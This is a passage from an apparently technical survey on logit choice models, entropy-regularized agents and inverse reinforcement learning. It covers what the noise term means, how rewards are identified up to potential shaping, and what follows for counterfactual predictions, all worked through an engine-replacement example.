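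*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) applies the general framework, with any strongly convex cost, to Q-learning by agents that observe only part of the state. *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems* (Melo, 2025) starts from W instead. In each period, before seeing the payoffs, a decision-maker sets the choice probabilities equal to the gradient of W at the options' total past payoffs. With a suitable noise scale, the average shortfall against the best single option in hindsight goes to zero, even if an adversary sets the payoffs. Melo proves this for logit, nested logit and other generalized extreme value models.

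Melo's rule is equivalent to "follow the regularized leader", a standard online learning algorithm that maximises past payoffs plus a regularizer Ω. The decision-maker can use the rule without a formula for Ω, which is useful because many generalized extreme value models have a simple formula for W but none for Ω.

### Which models contain which

Every well-behaved shock distribution corresponds to a regularizer, but with three or more actions, some regularizers don't correspond to any shock distribution. Mai and Jaillet order the models by generality. The model with Gumbel shocks is equivalent to the one with entropy regularization. The class of models with any fixed shock distribution is more general, and with three or more actions, the class of regularized models is strictly more general than that.

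With two actions, random shocks can produce any choice behavior that a regularizer can. Feng and colleagues prove that any smooth expected-maximum function for two actions comes from some distribution of the difference between the shocks. For Tsallis entropy, that distribution is uniform.

With three actions, a regularizer can make one option more attractive when another improves. Feng and colleagues give the example of a shopper who judges cameras by their reviews, with two models from a little-known brand and one from a famous brand. A good review of one little-known camera may raise the reputation of the other. Their formula for this is

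W(Q) = log( e^{Q(1)} + e^{Q(2)} + e^{Q(3)} + e^{(Q(1)+Q(2))/2} )

where options 1 and 2 are the little-known cameras. If Q(2) = 0 and Q(3) = 3, raising Q(1) from −10 to 2 raises the probability of buying camera 2 from 4.8% to 7.6%. No fixed shock distribution can do this. In each draw of the shocks, a rise in Q(1) leaves the totals for the other cameras unchanged, so a shopper may switch to camera 1 but never to camera 2.

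Hofbauer and Sandholm had already shown that no shock distribution reproduces the choice probabilities from the regularizer Σ_a log q(a) when there are four or more actions. They also give the exact conditions for each kind of model. For a regularizer, the matrix of derivatives of the choice probabilities must be symmetric and W must be convex. For shocks, the higher cross-derivatives must also alternate in sign, as they do in McFadden's family.

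Tsallis entropy fails this condition with four actions. Suppose actions 1 and 2 are worth 0 and actions 3 and 4 are worth far less. Raising action 2 to 0.1 moves 5% of choices from action 1 to action 2. If action 3 or action 4 is worth 0.8, the same rise moves only 3.3%. With a fixed shock distribution, the agent would therefore switch to action 3 in at most 1.7% of draws out of that 5%, and to action 4 in at most another 1.7%. In the remaining draws, at least 1.7% of the total, the agent would still choose action 1 when action 2 is worth 0 and actions 3 and 4 are both worth 0.8. But the sparse policy gives action 1 a probability of zero at those values.

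Mai and Jaillet restore the equivalence by letting the shock distribution vary with the values. They give the agent a set of possible distributions and assume that, at each Q, the one with the highest expected maximum applies. They show that these models and regularized models always produce the same policies. Their proof relies on a theorem of Feng and colleagues, whose construction is rather artificial. If q is the agent's vector of choice probabilities at a given Q, the construction picks one action at random, choosing a with probability q(a). It gives that action a shock of Ω(q) and every other action a shock of minus infinity, so the shocks determine the choice. The equivalence is mathematically exact, but it gives little reason to believe that people described by an arbitrary regularizer are responding to anything like hidden payoffs.

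Some sets of distributions are more natural. Suppose that the analyst knows the distribution F_a of each shock but not how the shocks depend on one another. Mai and Jaillet give the regularizer as

Ω(q) = Σ_a ∫_{1−q(a)}^{1} F_a^{-1}(t) dt

If each shock is exponential with scale σ, shifted to have mean zero, the integral is −σ q(a) log q(a) and the total is σH(q). The logit rule therefore does not require Gumbel shocks if the dependence between shocks can change with the action values. If the analyst knows only that each shock has mean zero and standard deviation s, the regularizer is Σ_a s √(q(a)(1 − q(a))), which makes bad choices much more common than under logit. For example, when the values of two actions differ by 10 and s = 1.28, to match Gumbel shocks of scale 1, the agent takes the worse action 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.005% under logit.

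These differences concern how choices respond when rewards change. In a single setting, logit can reproduce any set of positive probabilities if the analyst can choose the rewards freely. For the commuter with a bus dissimilarity of 0.5, a logit model fits the shares of 0.414, 0.293 and 0.293 exactly by making the train worth 0.35 more than a bus. If the company then withdraws the blue bus, nested logit predicts that half of commuters will take the train, while logit predicts 59%.

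### Recovering values from choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller's method usually relies on the logit rule to recover value differences from choice frequencies. *Duality in dynamic discrete-choice models* (Chiong, Galichon and Shum, 2016) uses convex duality to recover these differences under almost any shock distribution. The gradient of W turns values into probabilities, so the gradient of its conjugate turns probabilities back into values, up to a constant common to all actions in the state.

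To compute this, the analyst draws many shock vectors from the assumed distribution and assigns each one to an action. The assigned shock is the vector's entry for that action. The assignment must make the total of the assigned shocks as large as possible while keeping each action's share of the draws equal to its observed frequency. Economists know this problem from matching workers to jobs, and standard linear-programming software solves it. The average assigned shock is Ω at the observed frequencies. The constraint on each action's share has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the average assigned shock changes as that share rises. The action's value is the negative of this multiplier.

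Mathematicians call this kind of assignment optimal transport because it moves one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) includes the work of Chiong and colleagues among the econometric uses of optimal transport duality.

The choice of shock distribution matters most when an action is rare. The table shows how much better the more popular of two actions must be to explain its popularity, in standard deviations of the difference between their shocks.

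| Probability of the better action | Gumbel shocks | Normal shocks | Uniform difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.53 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.81 | 3.09 | 1.73 |

Gumbel and normal shocks give similar answers for choice probabilities up to about 0.99. Zurcher replaced an engine in fewer than 1% of the months that Rust studied, so most of Rust's data come from the region where the shape of the distribution starts to matter. Chiong and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the shock distribution, but their method makes it easier to compare results under several distributions.

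Chiong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated manager of a natural resource, who can extract all of it, extract part of it or wait. The resource has 30 possible sizes, and the shocks are correlated normal variables, for which the choice probabilities have no simple formula. Given the true choice probabilities and 5,000 draws of the shocks, the method recovered the rewards almost exactly. With a finite number of draws, a range of values can fit equally well, but with 1,000 draws the range was usually a single point and otherwise narrower than 0.01.

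Errors in the estimated probabilities reduced accuracy more. With 100 managers observed for 100 periods each, the estimates explained on average only 34% of the variation in the reward for full extraction and 77% for partial extraction. With 1,000 managers and 1,000 periods, the figures were 93% and 98%. These averages exclude states where the simulated managers never chose one of the actions, because the observed frequencies there do not determine the values.

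## What the shock or the entropy term stands for

Researchers who accept the logit rule disagree about why choices vary. At least five explanations lead to the same formula and fit the same recorded choices equally well. They have different implications for how well off the agent is, how its behaviour will change in new circumstances, and what a machine should do with the inferred reward.

### Five explanations

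In Rust's model, the agent makes no errors, and the shock is a circumstance that the agent sees but the analyst does not, such as a full workshop.

Random utility theory, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, attributes variation in choices to variation in tastes. A person may prefer tea today and coffee tomorrow, or different people in the same observed state may want different things. The agent still chooses what it values most at the time, but no record of outside circumstances would explain the choice.

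Machine-learning researchers often treat the randomness as error and call the agent "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose formula has the same form. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states the premise that people have a hidden reward function and pick the better option more reliably as the difference in reward grows. A rationality parameter, which is 1/σ in the notation used here, sets how reliably they do so. Game theorists call the same rule a quantal response, and Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built an equilibrium concept on it in 1995. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent has to know the value of every action exactly. This makes the rule an odd description of limited intelligence, since the agent calculates the values without error and still sometimes picks a worse action.

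Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, and point to an explanation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) in which entropy measures the cost of information. The agent does not know what the options are worth and can learn before choosing, at a price of λ for each unit by which it reduces the entropy of its beliefs. The best strategy gives

P(a) = P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ_b P₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

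where v(a) is the true value of option a and P₀(a) is how often the agent takes a on average over everything it thinks possible. If the options look alike beforehand, the P₀ terms cancel and the logit rule remains, with σ = λ. Rawat and Rust note that this is a model of a single decision, and that a sequential version needs the agent's beliefs as a state variable. Jakub Steiner, Colin Stewart and Matějka solved such a problem in 2017. Their solution resembles dynamic logit with a bias towards a default rule, which makes the agent slow to react when circumstances change.

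The remaining explanation places the randomness outside the demonstrator. Under Jaynes's principle, the probabilities describe what the analyst does not know, and the causal-entropy model includes no claim about the demonstrator beyond the feature counts. For Haarnoja and colleagues, σ only controls exploration, and the designer of the learning algorithm can lower it later.

### What the randomness is worth to the agent

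With σ = 1, two options worth 0 each have a log-sum of 0.693. If the shocks are unseen circumstances or passing tastes, the agent's expected welfare is 0.693. If the shocks are mistakes, the agent gets 0 whichever option it picks.

The table also includes a menu of two options, worth 1 and 0. Under every explanation, the agent chooses the better option 73% of the time. In the information-cost row, the agent knows that one option is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which.

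| Source of the randomness | Options worth 0 and 0 | Options worth 1 and 0 | Only the option worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen circumstances or passing taste | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1 |
| Mistakes | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Cost of information | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |

The agent with an information cost also earns 0.73 on average, minus 0.11 for finding out which option is better. An economist using the log-sum would therefore report a gain of 0.31 from adding the worthless option, when the agent may have lost 0.27, or 0.38 with the information cost.

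The soft Bellman equation does not fit the mistake explanation well, because it counts future shocks as a benefit. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) make this objection in *Dynamic Random Utility* and cite a model by Shaowei Ke (2018) that avoids it. Ke's agent has fixed preferences, expects to make mistakes, and so prefers menus without bad options. In the two-state engine example, the two explanations predict similar behaviour but different values. An owner who chooses by softmax and correctly expects to keep doing so, but gets no benefit from it, replaces a lightly worn engine 22% of the time and a heavily worn one 44% of the time, compared with 20% and 41% for an owner with Gumbel shocks. But the value of starting with a lightly worn engine is −10.3 for the owner who makes mistakes and −4.0 for the owner with shocks. A contract forbidding replacement would leave either owner with a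 value of −9, so the first would pay up to 1.3 for it and the second would demand about 5 to accept it.

### When the stakes or the information change

If all rewards rise tenfold and σ stays the same, the probability of choosing the better of the options above rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. Whether σ stays the same depends on what the randomness is. If it comes from events such as a full workshop, a higher price for engines gives no reason for σ to change. If it comes from mistakes, a constant σ is an extra assumption, since people may take more care when more is at stake or do worse under pressure.

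When information has a cost, the stakes determine how confident the agent must be to choose without checking which option is better. Suppose that λ = 1, one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the first is the better one. Checking is then not worth the cost, so the agent always takes the first option, even in the 20% of cases where the second is better and the logit rule would give the second a probability of 0.73. The same happens whenever the belief exceeds 0.73. If the prize is 10 instead of 1, this threshold rises to 0.99995, and an agent with the same belief of 0.8 checks. Someone who fitted a logit model to the low-stakes choices would wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes the second option.

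Clearer labels make information easier to get, which makes choices sharper and the agent better off. They have no effect on someone who already knows the options and whose tastes vary. In Rust's case, better records help the analyst without changing behaviour, but a change in the hidden circumstances does change it. For example, if the bus company doubled the size of its workshop, the shocks would shrink, and a σ estimated from the old records would overstate how erratic Zurcher's choices were after the change.

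### Should a machine act by softmax?

An engineer who has inferred a reward can build a machine that maximises it or one that follows the softmax policy used to explain the data. If the randomness in the observed choices was error, the machine should maximise the reward, because copying the policy would reproduce the mistakes.

Even if the shocks were real, a machine that cannot see them should still maximise rather than use softmax. The owner benefited from matching the choice to the shock, whereas the machine would only copy the frequencies of the owner's choices. In the engine example, a softmax machine that starts with a lightly worn engine earns −10.1, and the shocks it receives average zero. A machine that always keeps the engine earns −9. To reach the owner's −4.0, the machine would have to learn about the shocks, for instance by asking the owner each month. If softmax instead reflects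 the difficulty of getting information, the machine should take the best action given what it can find out, and finding out may be much easier for it than for a person.

Softmax is appropriate for predicting or simulating people, and while an algorithm is still exploring. It may also be appropriate when the inferred weights are doubtful, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature counts but not to one that maximises the inferred reward.

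### A taste for menus and for early decisions

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, showed that the agent in the dynamic logit model always prefers a larger menu, however bad the added options, because each option brings another draw of the shock. They consider this too strong because choosing takes effort, and they write that they would sometimes prefer one great option to that option plus several awful ones.

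Their alternative gives a future menu of n options the value

E[ max_a ( Q(a) + ε(a) ) ] − κ log n

where κ measures aversion to choice. The equivalent entropy agent receives H(q) − κ log n. Setting κ = 0 gives the standard model. At κ = 1 the agent pays for any departure from choosing uniformly at random, which gives the values in the information-cost row of the table. Every κ gives the same logit probabilities within a menu, so only choices between menus, or about when to choose, can reveal it.

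In one of the paper's examples, a student can work, which leads to one job, or go to college, which leads to a choice of two, and all the outcomes are equally good. The probability of college is 2^{β(1−κ)}/(1 + 2^{β(1−κ)}). With β = 0.9, this is 65% in the standard model (κ = 0), 50% at κ = 1 and 35% at κ = 2. In another example, which ignores price, someone who would skip 20% of a magazine's issues if she bought them singly is more likely than not to subscribe once κ exceeds 0.32, because subscribing spares her the weekly decision. An agent with κ = 1 wants to add an option to a menu of n only if it would choose that option from the larger menu more than 1/(n + 1) of the time.

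The standard agent also prefers to decide early. Frick and colleagues give the example of a student with offers from two PhD programmes, who can commit before or after the visit days and will attend them either way. Waiting has no downside and may bring information, so a rational student waits. In the standard model with independent shocks, however, the student is more likely to commit early whatever the parameters. With β = 0.9 and equally good programmes, the value of an early decision is 0.9 × 0.693 and that of a late one 0.81 × 0.693, so the student commits early 51.6% of the time. The student receives the shock when choosing and, because of discounting, prefers to receive it sooner.

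Frick and colleagues blame the assumption that every action has its own shock, including actions that only change later options. This assumption also makes the agent give up flexibility at random. If a student can have either one job offer or that offer plus an equally good second one, she takes the single offer 35% of the time in the model. Fudenberg and Strzalecki think the agent may value options too much, while Frick and colleagues think it does not value them consistently enough.

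In the model that Frick and colleagues prefer, shocks apply only to what the agent consumes now, so two actions with the same immediate outcome share a shock. Using the wrong model can distort estimates. Suppose a buyer can take good A today, or wait and then choose between A and B. Both goods are worth 0 on average, and the shocks to consumption are independent and normal. If the true discount factor is 0.6, the buyer waits 63% of the time. An analyst who wrongly adds a shock to the act of waiting would estimate a discount factor of 0.85. When most buyers take the good at once, the analyst's estimate is too low instead.

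The main argument for shocks to actions is that they avoid the zero-probability problem, which led Rust to use them and which returns if shocks attach only to consumption. Suppose someone picks x over y 51% of the time when she consumes her choice immediately. If she has to choose a day ahead, before she knows tomorrow's shocks, a model with independent shocks only to consumption predicts that she picks x every time. Fudenberg and Strzalecki find this implausible, and think that a version in which she gradually learns about later shocks would be too hard to compute.

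Frick and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off. Some problems have enough variation in immediate payoffs for their model to be estimated, and they cite Ariel Pakes's 1986 study of patent renewals as an early case. Elsewhere they suggest including both kinds of shock and estimating the weight on each. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how common it is for people to prefer larger or smaller menus, or earlier or later decisions. The criticism is weakest for decisions like Zurcher's, where keeping and replacing an engine both have immediate costs that vary from month to month, and stronger for enrolments, contracts and subscriptions. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) handles a related problem by letting the value of deferring a decision depend on the menu, as a measure of how hard the decision is.

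### When the assumed noise is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the behavioural model an analyst can tolerate when data are unlimited. The analyst infers a reward by assuming one model when the data come from another. Under a strict test, the inferred reward must rank all policies as the true reward does. Under a looser test, the two rewards need only have the same optimal policies.

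A model that assumes perfect optimality fails both tests for any error. The Boltzmann-rational model, the softmax of the ordinary Q that Bayesian IRL uses, passes the looser test if every action has positive probability and the best action in each state is the most common one. No equally simple condition exists for the causal-entropy model, because its agent may favour an action that is not the best. With β = 0.9, for example, the agent values a choice between two worthless options tomorrow at 0.62 and a sure 0.5 tomorrow at 0.45, so it prefers the worthless options. On the strict test, the only error that either softmax model tolerates is an error in σ.

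The difference appears in the engine example, where the true costs are 2 for a replacement and 1 for running a heavily worn engine, and the best policy is never to replace.

| Owner's behaviour | Model the analyst fits | Inferred replacement cost | Best policy under the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | Boltzmann-rational | 2.27 | Never replace |
| Boltzmann-rational | Causal entropy | 1.68 | Replace when heavily worn |
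| Softmax, expecting own mistakes | Causal entropy | 1.86 | Replace when heavily worn |

The running cost comes out as exactly 1 in all three cases. In the last two rows, a modest error in the noise model changes the best decision, although the example is sensitive because replacing was only 0.1 worse than keeping. The loss is also modest, since a machine that replaces heavily worn engines earns −9.5 under the true costs, against −9 for the best policy. A machine that copies the Boltzmann-rational owner's choice frequencies earns −10.5, so maximising a slightly wrong reward is better here than imitating the owner.

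An error in σ alone only rescales the reward. This does not matter for a machine that maximises the reward, but it makes one that acts by softmax too random or too deterministic. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the resulting loss, measured by the reward plus entropy. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so the loss is at most 1% of a problem-dependent constant for a 10% error, and at most 25% for a 50% error.

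Experiments suggest that σ can matter more than this in practice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four rationality settings in grid worlds, from nearly random experts to optimal ones, and measured the probability the learner gave to the best action. Assuming slightly too little rationality did less harm than assuming too much. The rationality setting explained more of the variation in results as the number of demonstrations grew, so extra data did not remove the problem. One likely reason σ mattered is that the prior over rewards in Bayesian methods limits how freely the inferred reward can rescale.

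Other errors can be far worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the reward. A slightly wrong discount factor or transition model is enough, partly because many rewards explain the same behaviour and the error can be large for some of them. These are worst cases over a wide class of rewards. An economist who assumes that costs rise linearly with mileage excludes most of the rewards that cause these large errors, but that assumption may be wrong. Skalse and Abate also report that a 2021 simulation study by Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

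People often depart from the logit rule systematically, and averaging over more data does not remove these departures. For example, people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and they dislike risk. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with demonstrators who attend to some features of a task and neglect others. In an ordinary model, this neglect would be mistaken for indifference. The paper's method gives each feature its own rationality parameter, then requests new demonstrations that attend to the neglected features. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs. It lowers the rationality parameter for comparisons that are probably biased, so that they count for less.

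*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies an error that dynamic models are designed to avoid, which is treating things that are useful only as means as good in themselves. Someone choosing between two cars considers how well each will age, so the choice reflects Q, not r. A method that applies the logit rule directly to r makes this error, and an agent trained on the result may pursue the means for their own sake. The soft Bellman equation separates r from Q by subtracting the future term, though only as accurately as the analyst knows β and p. Flexible rewards make such errors hard to notice. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that such rewards can absorb recording errors and missing options. If a road was closed and the analyst does not know it, the fitted reward will be too low for that road, as if drivers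 disliked it.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify both the reward and the behavioural model from a single record of behaviour, so an analyst who also wants to learn the noise model may need extra information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies in which people perform tasks with known rewards, which lets researchers estimate σ or people's beliefs about the transitions. The estimate then has to carry over to tasks where the reward is unknown. The problem is harder when the demonstrators are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if the analyst assumes only that the learner's average regret goes to zero, its behaviour generally reveals the preferred action in each state but not how the other actions compare. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational,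 the analyst can bound the error in every reward, and the bound depends on how often the learner visited each state.

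## Which rewards explain the same behaviour

An analyst with the right noise model, the right discount factor and unlimited data still cannot recover the reward. Under the logit rule, the ratio of two choice probabilities gives only the difference between two Q values, the relation that Hotz and Miller used:

log[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = [ Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ] / σ

Adding the same number to every Q value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. With n states and k actions, the analyst must recover nk rewards from only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so one number per state stays free. The two-state engine example has four rewards and two independent probabilities. The owner keeps a lightly worn engine (L) with probability 0.797 and a heavily worn one (H) with probability 0.591.

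The scale is also free, because behaviour depends only on r/σ. Knowing one payoff in dollars does not determine σ. If the analyst knows only that a replacement costs $2,000 in either state, every σ fits the data, with keeping worth 2σ − $2,000 in L and σ − $2,000 in H. If keeping a lightly worn engine is also known to cost nothing, σ must be $1,000. In what follows, σ = 1.

### Potential shaping

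Let h be any function of the state, and change the reward to

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

Machine-learning researchers use the term potential shaping for replacing a reward r(s,a) with r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′) | s,a] − h(s), where γ is the discount factor and h is a function of the state. If V solves the soft Bellman equation for r, then V − h solves it for r_h. Substituting r_h and V − h into the definition of Q cancels the expected h(s′) terms and leaves Q(s,a) − h(s), and the log-sum-exp of these values over actions is V(s) − h(s). Every Q value in a state shifts by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. The argument also works for other shock distributions, because the expected maximum shifts by −h(s) whenever every Q value does.

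No other change to the reward has this property. Suppose that r and r′ lead to the same policy π, with value functions V and V′. The logit rule then gives log π(a|s) in two ways:

r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)|s,a] − V(s) = r′(s,a) + β E[V′(s′)|s,a] − V′(s)

Solving for r′ gives r shaped by h = V − V′. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the same set through its value functions. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal and gives the agent the value v:

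r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The choices contain no information about v. Setting v to zero gives the simplest member of the set, log π itself.

In the engine example, adding a constant to h only adds a constant to every reward, so only the difference δ = h(L) − h(H) matters. Under the shaped reward, replacing a lightly worn engine costs δ more than replacing a heavily worn one. The true δ is zero, but every value of δ fits the owner's choices equally well.

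Both fields found this transformation in the 1990s. In his 1994 handbook chapter, Rust showed that a wide class of changes to the payoffs leaves the solution of a DDC model unchanged, which limits what an econometrician can learn. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping never changes the best policy in any ordinary MDP, so it can be used to give learning algorithms helpful bonus rewards. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then worked out exactly how much the choice data leave undetermined. Cao and colleagues later gave the corresponding result for entropy-regularised agents.

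In an ordinary MDP, however, potential shaping gives only some of the rewards that explain a given policy. Without shocks, the owner never replaces the engine if a replacement costs more than 1.9. Costs of 2, 3 and 100 explain the same behaviour, so the three rewards can't be told apart, although none is a shaped version of another. With shocks, each cost leads to a different replacement frequency, from which we can infer how strongly the owner prefers one action to another.

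The bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell studied, βh(s′) − h(s), depends on the state that actually follows, so rewards with and without it predict the same behaviour under any transitions. The r_h(s,a) used in econometrics instead contains the average of h(s′) under the original transitions, so if p changes, r_h and r generally predict different behaviour.

### The anchor theorem

Econometricians usually deal with the free numbers by assuming that they know the reward of one anchor action a* in every state. The other rewards then follow from the choice probabilities, a result that Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar. Since log π(a*|s) = Q(s,a*) − V(s), substituting the definition of Q gives

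V(s) = r(s,a*) − log π(a*|s) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a*) V(s′)

Everything in this equation except V is known. It is linear and, like the soft Bellman equation, has exactly one bounded solution. The remaining rewards are then

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The recursion gives the value of always taking the anchor action and receiving, each period, its reward plus the average shock that accompanies that choice.

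Suppose the analyst sets the reward for replacing the engine to 0. The owner replaces it with probability 0.2028 in L and 0.4088 in H, and a replacement always leads to L, so

V(L) = 1.5957 + 0.9V(L) = 15.957

V(H) = 0.8946 + 0.9V(L) = 15.256

The reward for keeping is −0.2266 + 15.957 − 0.9 × 15.256 = 2 in L, and the same calculation gives 1 in H. All four rewards are 2 higher than the true ones because the anchor is wrong by 2 in both states. An error that is the same in every state only adds a constant to all rewards, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities.

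Rust estimated the replacement cost in his bus study, although Kang describes replacement as an anchor whose payoff the analyst specifies in advance. Rust could estimate it because he assumed that it was the same at every mileage and set the running cost of a fresh engine to zero. With 90 mileage levels, those assumptions leave 90 unknowns to estimate from 90 choice probabilities, even without his assumption that running costs rise linearly with mileage.

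The theorem takes β as known, and an anchor does not help identify it. If replacing the engine has reward 0 in both states, any β fits the owner's choices exactly, with a reward for keeping the engine of 1.37 + 0.70β in L and 0.37 + 0.70β in H. The analyst can learn that the reward for keeping a heavily worn engine is 1 lower than for keeping a lightly worn one, but not how much weight the owner gives to the future. This is why Rust's evidence against a short-sighted manager depended on the shape of the cost function.

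Choices can reveal β if the analyst restricts the rewards further. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result of this kind by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) derives further conditions. If the rewards are known, the analyst can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust's example is a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

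### One change to the engine

Suppose that better oil stops wear in a lightly worn engine, so an engine kept in state L now stays in L. Rewards and all other transitions do not change. Both actions in L now lead to L, and the reward for keeping is 2 higher than for replacing, so the owner keeps a lightly worn engine with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.881. A lightly worn engine now has a higher value, which makes replacing a heavily worn one more attractive, so the probability of keeping an engine in state H falls from 0.591 to 0.382.

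The table shows what analysts would predict from the old data with different rewards. Each of these rewards reproduces the old choice probabilities exactly.

| Reward | Keep, L | Replace, L | Keep, H | Replace, H | Predicted keeping, L | Predicted keeping, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.382 |
| log π | −0.23 | −1.60 | −0.53 | −0.89 | 0.797 | 0.591 |
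| Replacing anchored at 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.382 |
| Keeping anchored at 0 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.750 | 0.693 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | 0.78 | −0.78 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.825 | 0.526 |

An analyst who uses log π as the reward predicts that behaviour will stay the same under any new transitions or any β. The log-sum-exp of log π is log 1 = 0 in every state, so V is zero everywhere and the future never affects the choice.

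Anchoring keeping at 0 gives predictions in the wrong direction in both states. This anchor leaves out the running cost of a worn engine, so the estimated payoff of replacing includes the later savings. In H, replacing costs 2 now but saves 1.9 in later running costs compared with keeping the engine forever, so the inferred payoff is −0.1. That saving depends on the old rate of wear, so it is wrong once the rate changes.

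The last row uses a normalisation that favours neither action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* covers this and other normalisations that fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action. For the engine, the last row's normalisation gives the right direction for both changes but greatly understates their size.

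These rewards correspond to different values of δ, which is 0 for the true reward, 0.5 for rewards that sum to zero, 0.70 for log π and 1 when keeping is the anchor. The analyst predicts the right direction only if δ is below 0.70. The analyst therefore has to judge whether it is reasonable to assume that a replacement costs about the same whatever the state of the old engine. This is plausible, and the workshop's invoices could confirm it.

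Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it rules out no pattern of behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about fitting the data, but the table supports Rawat and Rust on predicting behaviour under new transitions.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to transfer an anchored reward to an environment with new transitions, discounting or σ. Its method estimates the old and new problems together, which reduces the effect of errors in solving the old one. With unlimited data, it gives the same answer as estimating the reward first and then solving the new problem, so it does not correct a wrong anchor.

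### Predictions that do not need the reward

Equivalent rewards all give the same difference in value between two policies that start from the same state. Along any path, the shaping terms βh(s′) − h(s) cancel from one period to the next, so shaping lowers the value of every policy from a starting state s by h(s). For example, starting from L, the value under the true reward is −9 for always keeping the engine and −20 for always replacing it. With log π as the reward, the values are −4.96 and −15.96, but the difference is still 11.

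By the same reasoning, rewards that explain the same behaviour also make the same predictions as long as β and the transitions stay fixed. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* considers removing an option, for example from a treatment menu. If the bus company banned the replacement of lightly worn engines, every reward in the table would predict that the owner keeps a heavily worn one with probability 0.627 instead of 0.591. The predictions also agree if σ changes by a known factor.

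Rewards that differ only by shaping predict the same behaviour after a known amount is added to a payoff, because shaping a reward and then adding the amount gives the same result as adding it first. If the cost of a replacement rises by 0.5, they all predict that the probability of keeping rises to 0.858 in L and 0.689 in H. The analyst still needs the right β, and needs σ to convert a price rise in dollars into units of reward. An analyst who assumed β = 0 would fit the old data just as well but predict 0.866 and 0.705.

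Predictions about proportional changes can depend on which reward is anchored. A 25% increase in the replacement cost is the same rise of 0.5, but an analyst who had anchored the reward for replacing at 0 would add 25% of 0 and predict no response. It is therefore safer to predict the effect of a fixed subsidy than that of a subsidy set as a percentage of an unknown cost.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a general framework for deciding which predictions the data support, including those about non-additive changes in payoffs and changes in the available options. An earlier version states necessary and sufficient conditions, for both behaviour and welfare, that an analyst can check easily. In a model of firms entering and leaving a market and in an empirical model of farmland use, Kalouptsidi and colleagues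 found that the data determine some counterfactuals but not others. For welfare, without an anchor, the analyst can find the change in V under the ban and the fixed price rise, but not the level of V.

Data that do not determine a prediction may still limit it. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, derives sharp bounds on behaviour and on outcomes such as average welfare effects. For the engine, suppose the analyst knows only that the replacement costs in the two states differ by at most 0.2. After the change in wear, the probability of keeping the engine must then lie between 0.861 and 0.898 in L, and between 0.333 and 0.436 in H. These ranges are narrow enough to show whether the probability rises or falls in each state, without assuming that the two costs are equal.

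### Watching the same reward in two environments

More data from one environment cannot narrow the set of equivalent rewards, but data from a second one can. Let the subscripts 1 and 2 mark two environments that share a reward. For every state and action, both sides of this equation equal r(s,a):

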